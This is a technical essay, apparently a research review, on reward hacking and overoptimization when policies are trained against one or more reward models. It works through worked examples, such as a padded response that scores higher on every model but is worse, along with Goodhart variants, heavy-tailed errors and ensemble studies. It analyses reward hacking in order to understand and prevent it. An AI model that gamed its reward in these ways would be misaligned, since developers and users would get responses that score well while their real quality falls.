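A policy that always gives the padded response scores higher on both models than a policy that always gives the good one, and its true reward is 2 points lower. So the Pareto premise is false here, and no non-negative weights can reproduce the true reward. If one allows negative weights, there is exactly one solution:

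r* = −5r₁ + 6r₂

For the good response this gives −5 + 6 = 1, and for the padded one −10 + 9 = −1. The sign condition fails, but the linear form still holds. So does Pareto indifference, because two policies with equal scores on both models have equal true rewards.

Rewriting the formula as r₂ − 5(r₁ − r₂) explains the odd weights. The two models agree on the plain and good responses and differ by half a point on the padded one. Their disagreement is the only sign of padding in the scores, so the formula has to subtract a large multiple of it. If model 2 gave the padded response 1.9, the weights would have to be −29 and 30. If it gave 2, no weights would work, because the two models would be identical. A developer who didn't already know the true reward would have no reason to choose weights like these.

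The linear form holds only because the example is so small. With three responses, two weights and a constant are enough to match three numbers. With a thousand responses and five reward models, five weights and a constant would have to match a thousand numbers, which is possible only in special cases.

Tolerating a limited loss doesn't help much here. Nascimento proves that, for a finite set of outcomes, the bound of half the largest loss is exact. In the example, the largest loss without any score falling is 2 points, from good to padded, so even the best non-negative sum is wrong by 1 point on some response. Scoring every response 0 does equally well.

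The sign condition can also fail for reward functions that fit people's judgements perfectly. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study a method that learns several reward functions from an expert's comparisons. The expert may also answer that two behaviours are incomparable, because each is better in some respect. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of reward functions explain the same answers equally well. In one such set for three objectives, each learned function equals −1/3 of the corresponding true objective plus 2/3 of each of the other two. If only the first true objective mattered, the true reward would be −1/3 of the first learned function plus 2/3 of each of the others, so the sign condition would fail. The condition still holds for a developer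 who values all the objectives equally, because their sum is the same in every set.

### Small steps

One could object to the padding example that nobody should train a policy until it always pads. Perhaps agreement between the reward models is reliable as long as the policy changes only a little.

Suppose the reference policy gives the plain response 50% of the time, the good one 40% and the padded one 10%. It scores 0.60 on model 1 and 0.55 on model 2, and its true reward is 0.30. Moving one percentage point of probability from the plain response to the padded one raises the scores to 0.62 and 0.565 but lowers the true reward to 0.29. A smaller shift would shrink these changes proportionally without reversing any of them, because expected scores and expected true reward are linear in the probabilities. The same shift is possible from any policy that gives the plain response some probability,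 however good that policy is.

The same problem arises whenever the condition fails, because the fourth step of the proof works for any sufficiently small multiple of z. Every policy that gives each response a nonzero probability then has policies arbitrarily close to it that score at least as high on every reward model but are worse.

The premise is no easier to satisfy if it compares new policies only with the reference policy. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however tiny, so the proof can start from the reference policy itself. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this kind of comparison to define reward hacking. A policy optimized for an imperfect reward is hacking it if its true reward is lower than that of a base policy, which in the paper's traffic simulator is typical human driving. The comparison is still a sensible way to decide whether training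 has done harm.

A small budget does limit the size of the loss. The one-point move above has a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.0006. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with KL divergence K has moved at most √(K/2) of its probability, which is 1.7% here. Each unit of probability moved can add at most 2 points to the loss, the distance between the best and worst responses, so any loss within this budget is below 0.04 points. With a budget of 0.5, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 point.

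Keeping training short thus protects a developer, but the protection comes from the budget and would be just as strong if the scores had fallen. Training does not necessarily take the harmful steps first. Moving probability from plain to good also raises both scores, and which moves come early depends on the training method and the reference policy.

### A single reward model

With only one reward model, the condition becomes r* = w₁r₁ + b(x). If w₁ is positive, the score ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. If w₁ is zero, all policies are equally good.

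Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved essentially this result for reinforcement learning in general in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another, and unhackable otherwise. They prove that if the set of policies includes every possible choice of action probabilities, an unhackable pair must rank all policies identically, unless one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

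When whole policies can be mixed, take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and consider all mixtures of the two. For any other policy, one of these mixtures has the same proxy reward and one has the same true reward. If these are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If they are the same mixture for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

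A proxy reward that is safe when a robot follows a fixed plan can mislead when its policy is random. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but its proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. Among fixed plans, this omission is harmless, because a plan with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. But suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, while another cleans the bedroom and the kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The first has a higher proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, but a lower true reward, 1 against 1.8.

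Skalse and colleagues also claim that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by also requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking.

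The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the impossibility result applies to any set of policies that has volume in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the set of policies whose reward is within any small distance of the best achievable. It also includes the set of policies within a given KL divergence of a reference policy, if that policy gives every response some probability. Actual networks may be an exception, because a fixed number of parameters need not produce a set with volume. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite set without volume that allows a useful unhackable proxy and another that does not. So for a real language model, the weighted-sum condition is sufficient for the guarantee but may not be necessary.

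More reward models make the guarantee easier to obtain, since all of them agree on fewer pairs of policies. The standard is still strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A single misranked pair makes a reward hackable, even if training would never come across it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't establish whether the policy that training produces does well or badly. Likewise, if the Pareto premise fails, a policy with higher scores isn't guaranteed to be better, but it may still be better most of the time.

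### Harsanyi's theorem with the true reward as the aggregate

The condition is Harsanyi's theorem applied to reward models. Responses correspond to outcomes, policies to lotteries, reward models to individuals, and the true reward to the group's utility. The theorem's expected-utility premises hold automatically because a policy's expected score on each reward model and its expected true reward are both averages over its responses.

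But in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) treat the aggregate as a ranking that a social planner constructs for a society. The planner must be benevolent, which they express as a strong Pareto condition, and impartial, so that it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. With some further axioms, these requirements determine the weights that Harsanyi left open. The planner rescales each person's utility to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, then adds the utilities.

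A developer doesn't construct the true reward in this way. The developer's decisions don't change how much worse a padded answer is for its reader, and there is no reason to be benevolent or impartial towards reward models. So the developer can't use fairness to choose the weights, and choosing the wrong ones can do harm even when the condition holds.

Li and colleagues analyse such a case, in which a policy can answer in two ways. The first always gives a short answer, which is correct 10% of the time. The second gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. If the true reward is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, the first scores 0.19 and the second 0.83, but with equal weights the first scores 1.10 and the second 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of a common training algorithm will then settle on the first, wherever it starts.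 When they trained the language model Qwen3-4B on the plain sum of correctness and brevity, it solved 22% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 58% under their own method. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse. The weights are at fault in these cases, not the Pareto premise, because one score fell as the other rose.

### The circularity objection

Because of this equivalence, the Pareto premise can't independently support the weighted sum. The premise holds for the true reward only if that reward is already a weighted sum of the scores, with no negative weights. A developer who doubts that any such sum tracks quality therefore has the same grounds for doubting the premise.

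The equivalence alone is no objection, because the premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is, and nobody rejects geometry for that reason. But a proof is useful to someone who doubts its conclusion only if they can have reasons to believe the premises that don't depend on the conclusion. Someone can find the axioms of geometry convincing without ever having measured a triangle. Harsanyi's own argument also has this advantage, since ethical individualism supports the Pareto condition without any mention of sums.

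A similar reason is hard to find for reward models. A developer might know that quality is a sum of separately scored parts, as an exam mark is the sum of the marks for its questions. The premise would then be true, but the developer would have derived it from the conclusion.

The other possible source is experience. A developer could collect pairs of policies in which one scores higher on every reward model, and ask people which policy gives better answers. This doesn't require knowing the weights, so a long run of successes would be evidence for the premise, and the reply is right to that extent. But the evidence would cover only policies like those tested. In the three-response example, a developer who tested only policies that replace plain answers with good ones would find that the premise held every time but learn nothing about padding. The developer could also use the same human judgements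 to check directly whether a weighted sum predicts quality, and the Pareto premise would add little to that check.

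## How quality first rises and then falls as a score is maximized

When the weighted-sum condition fails, some policy scores higher than another on every reward model but is worse. This doesn't establish that training ever reaches such a policy. In most experiments, the true reward first rises with the score, then falls as the score keeps rising. Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single reward model, but it is still relevant to the Pareto premise. With one reward model, the premise is just that a higher score means a better policy, and training on a weighted sum of several reward models also maximizes a single score.

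### An experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring the fall directly would take a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The smaller models are proxies for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

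The experiments used two methods to raise the proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The second method was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

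Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They measure the score from the reference policy's level, so it is zero when d is zero. The formulas that fit best were

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

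Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. The second can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

### What moved the peak, and what didn't

Larger proxy models did better. In both formulas, b shrank smoothly as the proxy model grew, which makes the peak higher and puts it further from the reference policy. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxy models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

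Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

The most awkward finding for ordinary practice is that the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. A penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

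The two methods are hard to compare by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it to achieve the same gain. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the curves look much more alike, though reinforcement learning still needs a larger rise in the proxy score at first, but peaks at a higher gold score.

The experiment uses a gold model in place of human raters, so it leaves out mistakes in human labels, such as a preference for answers that only look right. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that their design gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy model approaches the size of the gold model.

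### Measurements since then

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this rise and fall in quality as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In these methods, overoptimization can begin before the first pass through the data is complete.

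Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

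where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Roughly speaking, a budget of K allows a policy to pick the best of about exp(K) draws, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which only a share p is relevant, so there is no point in a budget much above log(pM).

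They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy model, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M accounted for only 57.1%. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain, though the square root fit better for the larger proxy models. Under either form, the peak gain grows slowly. If it is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

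The theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it reverses. In the theory, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so the expected true reward never falls as the expected proxy score rises. It can fall only if the reward model's scores are not such an estimate. The tests also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy to future work.

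*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives another reason not to treat KL divergence as a universal measure of overoptimization. It examines a training method that rewards the policy for varied output instead of penalizing its distance from a reference policy. This method led to severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without immediately collapsing. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable and close to the reference policy, which is compatible with the finding that the penalty works like early stopping.

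### Why the true reward turns

One can calculate the turning point for an idealized form of training, the exponential reweighting that gives the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty, and s(y) for the score that the developer maximizes. For a single prompt,

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λ s(y)) / Z(λ)

At λ = 0 this is the reference policy. As λ grows, each response gains or loses probability depending on whether its score is above or below the current average:

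dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) × (s(y) − E_λ[s])

Here E_λ is the average under the policy π_λ. Multiplying both sides by the true reward r*(y) and adding over all responses gives

dE_λ[r*]/dλ = E_λ[s r*] − E_λ[s] × E_λ[r*] = Cov_λ(s, r*)

The true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score under the current policy. The true reward rises as long as responses that score above average also tend to be better than average, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. The score itself changes at a rate equal to its variance, which is never negative, so the score never falls. With several prompts, each rate is the average of the rates within each prompt.

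The covariance changes during training because the policy changes. A developer who tests a reward model on responses from the reference policy learns about the covariance at λ = 0, which may be quite different from the covariance later in training.

The example with a plain, a good and a padded response shows both the rise and the fall in quality. Suppose the reference policy gives these responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the developer adds the two models' scores with a weight of 1 each. The total scores are then 0, 2 and 3.5, while the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

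| λ | Plain | Good | Padded | Model 1 | Model 2 | True reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 16% | 76% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2% | 65% | 33% | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.31 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 30% | 70% | 1.70 | 1.35 | −0.39 | −0.63 |

At first nearly all the probability lies on the plain and good responses, and the total ranks those two correctly. By λ = 2 the plain response has almost no probability, which leaves the good response and the padded one, and the total ranks these two in the wrong order. True reward peaks at 0.67, when λ ≈ 0.99.

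Both reward models' expected scores rise throughout, because both models rank the three responses in the same order as the total. The Pareto premise therefore implies that the developer should prefer the policy at λ = 3 to the reference policy, even though true reward is 0.77 lower at λ = 3. A small harmful step is available from the start whenever the weighted-sum condition fails, as it does here, but this kind of training takes more helpful steps first.

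### Four variants of Goodhart's law

We can use the covariance to find where the true reward starts to fall, but not to explain why higher-scoring responses stop being better. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

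Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. Suppose a score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both follow normal distributions, and both average zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response with score c is then

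c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of only 2. But a response with a score of 6 has an expected true reward of 3, so a higher score is still better, and noise of this kind can't produce a peak. The covariance argument leads to the same conclusion. When score and true reward are jointly normal, reweighting changes their averages but not their covariance, so if the average true reward rises at first, it keeps rising.

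In extremal Goodhart, optimization produces responses outside the range where the relation between score and quality held. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn to favour length without limit, and a policy trained against it will then write answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall in quality in their experiments. The padded response is another case, because it was too rare at the start to affect the relation between score and quality.

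Causal Goodhart occurs when the score tracks something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may be longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

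### Heavy-tailed errors

Extremal failures are especially severe if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. One can construct such a policy by slightly raising the probability of scores above some very high threshold t, from q to c/t. Those scores then contribute at least c to the expected score, while the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q).

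Suppose q is 1/t², which is a heavy tail, and take c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. The expected score rises by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If q were exp(−t), which is not a heavy tail, the same change to the policy would produce a KL divergence of about 10. A KL penalty can therefore discourage the change in the second case, but has little effect in the first.

The first policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed, such a small change can't raise it much, so the developer gets a huge score with almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. By contrast, they prove that weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if neither the error nor the true reward is heavy-tailed, the two are independent, and the true reward has no upper limit.

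These theorems are hard to apply in practice. A language model has a finite set of possible responses, so its scores have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can resemble a heavy tail over a wide range. Only some high-scoring policies are catastrophic, and training may not find them. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, most of their samples looked light-tailed and none was clearly heavy-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the expected score by less than 0.03. The reassuring theorem is no easier to apply, because it requires errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't.

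Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for an ever higher score still raises the goal without limit. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors accompany low values of the goal, so selecting for a higher score drives the goal to its minimum. Independent errors do less harm, since in the catastrophic case of Kwa and colleagues the true reward only returns to the reference policy's level. Quality falls below that level, as in the padding example, only if errors in the policy's favour occur mainly on bad responses.

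### Errors that do no harm

An error in a score also does nothing to a policy until training acts on it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. These adjust the parameters step by step in the direction that raises the expected score. In the simplest case they analyse, each response has its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. During training, the logit grows at the rate

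π(y) × (s(y) − E[s])

Policy gradient multiplies each logit's growth rate by π(y), so a response that starts out rare gains slowly. In the three-response example, the good response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.39 × (2 − 0.815) ≈ 0.46, and the padded one's at 0.01 × (3.5 − 0.815) ≈ 0.03, about 17 times more slowly. Under exponential reweighting, the padded response's logit grows faster than the good one's, in the ratio 3.5 to 2. If one follows policy gradient in small steps, the true reward passes 0.9 while the padded response still has a probability of about 1% or less. The padded response eventually takes over because its score is the highest, but this happens much later than under exponential reweighting, and after the true reward has reached a much higher peak.

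Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of harmless error. The first is a wrong score that lies below the policy's initial average, because training generally moves probability away from such a response anyway. The second is a wrong score for a response that the initial policy hardly ever produces. They prove that the second kind has a negligible effect over a training run of a given length if the response is rare enough. The maximum probability allowed for the response shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, so the result does not protect against unlimited training.

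Some reward model errors even help training. If the policy already often produces a mediocre response, training can shift probability toward that response and stall for an arbitrarily long time, even though a better response exists. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this. For the same reason, giving credit for partly correct solutions can slow training if the initial policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

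The proofs assume a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on actual language models. They designed measures of reward model accuracy that account for how much each error harms training. These measures typically predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so developers can't yet reliably tell in advance which errors will matter.

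### The turning point belongs to the path

The score at which the true reward peaks is called the proxy point. It depends on the optimizer's path, which is the sequence of policies it goes through, and not just on the reward model, because policies with the same score can differ in quality. A policy that always gives the good response scores 1 on model 1 and has a true reward of 1. A policy that gives the plain and padded responses half the time each also scores 1 on model 1, but its true reward is −0.5. The common claim that a reward model is reliable up to some score and misleading past it therefore only has a meaning for a particular path.

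The reference policy affects how high the true reward rises and when it starts to fall. If the padded response starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, and the good response gets the difference, the true reward under exponential reweighting peaks at 0.97, where model 1's score is about 1.00 instead of 0.93. A better reference policy can also leave less room for improvement, or none. If it already gives the good response 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the covariance is negative from the start, so the true reward falls immediately, from a model 1 score of 1.00.

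The peak also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling from the original reference policy reaches its highest true reward, 0.84, at n = 6, where Model 1's score is 1.01. Exponential reweighting reaches only 0.67, at a Model 1 score of 0.93. A developer who used 0.93 as the stopping point for best-of-n would have stopped too early.

The model 2 score at which the true reward peaks also depends on the other rewards in the sum. It is 0.88 when the developer trains on both models with equal weights, and 0.95 when the developer trains on model 2 alone, from the same reference policy and by the same method. Adding a third reward model that scores the padded response −2 and the other responses 0 makes the totals 0, 2 and 1.5. The true reward then rises throughout training, so model 2 has no proxy point. A developer who measures each reward model's proxy point separately therefore can't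 assume that those values hold when training on the sum.

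## Errors that every reward model makes together

In the padding example, both reward models overrate the padded response, so both scores rise while the true reward falls. Whether actual reward models overrate the same responses is an empirical question that many experiments only seem to answer.

Experiments often show only that the weighted sum of the scores rose while quality fell. If one of the scores also fell, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues on correctness and brevity, the Pareto premise doesn't apply, and a developer can attribute the drop in quality to the weights rather than to errors the reward models share.

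An experiment counts against the premise only if one policy has a higher expected score than another on every component reward model, over the same prompts, but lower quality on a separate measure. The rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured meets this standard, but only for a single reward model, where the sum is the same as its one component. The developer may have trained the two policies on anything, since the premise covers every pair.

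### Qualities that no score measures

Even if every score is accurate, the scores can mislead if they all leave some quality unmeasured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case by modelling a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The person's utility strictly increases with each of several attributes of the world. The robot's objective also strictly increases with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The attributes compete for resources, so once all resources are in use, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

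Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because these are easier to measure. The following table adds invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

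| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Utility first rises, partly because the starting state leaves some resources unused, and then falls below its initial level. Both measured attributes end higher than they started, so this counts as a counterexample to the Pareto premise, even though neither measurement has any error.

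Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on some state, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute.

Optimizing an incomplete objective isn't necessarily bad for the person. But suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Then optimizing any incomplete objective can push utility as low as one likes, provided that the minimum of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. The set is unbounded if gains in one attribute can always make up for losses in another. For instance, if utility is A + B and resources require that A + B is at most 10, a robot can raise A forever while B falls by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. The set is bounded if each extra unit of an attribute is worth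 less than the one before and each lost unit hurts more.

These theorems concern a single objective, so they don't guarantee that every measured attribute rises. If the designers in the example gave engagement ten times the weight of revenue, revenue would fall from 2 to about 1, and the Pareto premise would not apply.

It is also unclear how closely language models resemble this world of scarce resources. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS, 2020) lists the applicability of the results to then-current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. Some qualities of a response compete for the reader's limited attention, since each added detail leaves less of it for the main point. Others, such as correct spelling and accuracy, hardly compete.

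### Training on the lowest score

Reward models can fail together because of omissions or because they all inaccurately measure the quality they are meant to capture. Researchers have mostly studied the second kind of failure with ensembles, which are groups of reward models that estimate the same quality.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and each member of the main ensembles had 44 million. The five members learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs they also reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree on about that share of comparisons.

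They compared three ways to combine the five scores for each response. The first takes the average. The second subtracts a multiple of the variance between members from the average, which penalizes disagreement. The third takes the lowest score, so a response does well only if every member rates it highly.

Training on the lowest score comes closest to testing the Pareto premise. A policy's expected lowest score cannot exceed its expected score on any member. If the five members give the reference policy average scores between 0.9 and 1.1, and training raises the expected lowest score to 1.5, then every member's average must have risen to at least 1.5. A rise in the average of the five doesn't guarantee that every member's score rose, because one member could account for the whole increase. A small rise in the lowest score doesn't guarantee it either. If one response scores 3 and 0 on two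 members and its replacement scores 1 on both, the lowest score rises from 0 to 1 but the first member's score falls from 3 to 1.

The results for best-of-n sampling favour the premise. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold score didn't fall when Coste and colleagues used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it fell when they used the average score and a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three methods beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

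Reinforcement learning gave a less favourable result. Without a KL penalty, training on the lowest score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. If the lowest score kept rising while the gold score fell, even the lowest of the five scores was becoming too high. This is an inference, because the main curves show the combined score, not the five individual scores. A KL penalty of 0.01 removed the decline in the gold score without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

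Coste and colleagues explain that using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models protects a policy as long as, for each response, at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. The policy's expected true reward is then at least its expected lowest score. But the true reward can still fall towards that limit while every score rises, because the models can all underestimate a better response. Suppose that two models both give 0.3 to a response with a true reward of 1, and both give 0.5 to a response with a true reward of 0.5. Switching from the first response to the second raises both scores but halves the true reward, although neither model overestimates either response.

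### Failures common to a whole ensemble

Reward models that differ only in the random seed used in the last stage of training may be too similar, because most of what they have learned comes from pretraining, when the underlying language model learns from a large body of text. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they turned each language model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing forum posts, holding a helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with their source.

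On responses like those in their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on forum summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed more on optimized responses. When one model selected the best of 16 candidates for a forum summary or a dialogue, a model from a different pretraining run selected another candidate more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also gave the selected response much higher scores than models from other runs did. The models in an ensemble that shares its pretraining can therefore all score a response highly for a reason that has little to do with its quality.

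Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. They also found that taking the lowest score in an ensemble worked less well than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

The zero point of each reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the lowest score that an ensemble of reward models gives a response is meaningless unless their zero points match. To align the zero points, the researchers added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

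Some failures persisted even in the ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Policies trained for factual consistency produced summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality produced summaries that were too long, and the dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that all the members share. In one real example, every member of an insufficiently diverse ensemble gave an above-average score to a long reply that did not answer the user. A policy that gave this reply instead of an average one would score higher on every member, so it would count as better under the Pareto premise.

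This evidence is direct, but it comes from one response. The broader comparisons report combined scores and evaluations by larger models, not each member's expected score before and after training. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their main evaluator, a larger reward model, was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models and might share their errors. They therefore also asked a separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, which response was better.

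The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they used different labels. Coste and colleagues took labels from a gold model and reversed some at random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons of dialogue and forum summaries. Random mistakes don't favour any kind of answer, but when human raters tend to prefer long answers, all five models in the ensemble learn to score long answers higher.

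### Separating shared error from disagreement

The benefit of a larger ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, preprint, August 2026) derives this relationship for judges, meaning both reward models and language models that grade responses. It treats each judge's score for a response as the sum of the response's quality, an offset that is the same for all responses to that prompt, and an error that varies between responses. Only the varying error can change which response wins.

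Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the judges also have the same offset for each prompt, their expected disagreement, which is the variance of their scores around the average, is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

These two quantities add up to σ². For five judges with σ² = 1, the formulas give the following values.

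| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

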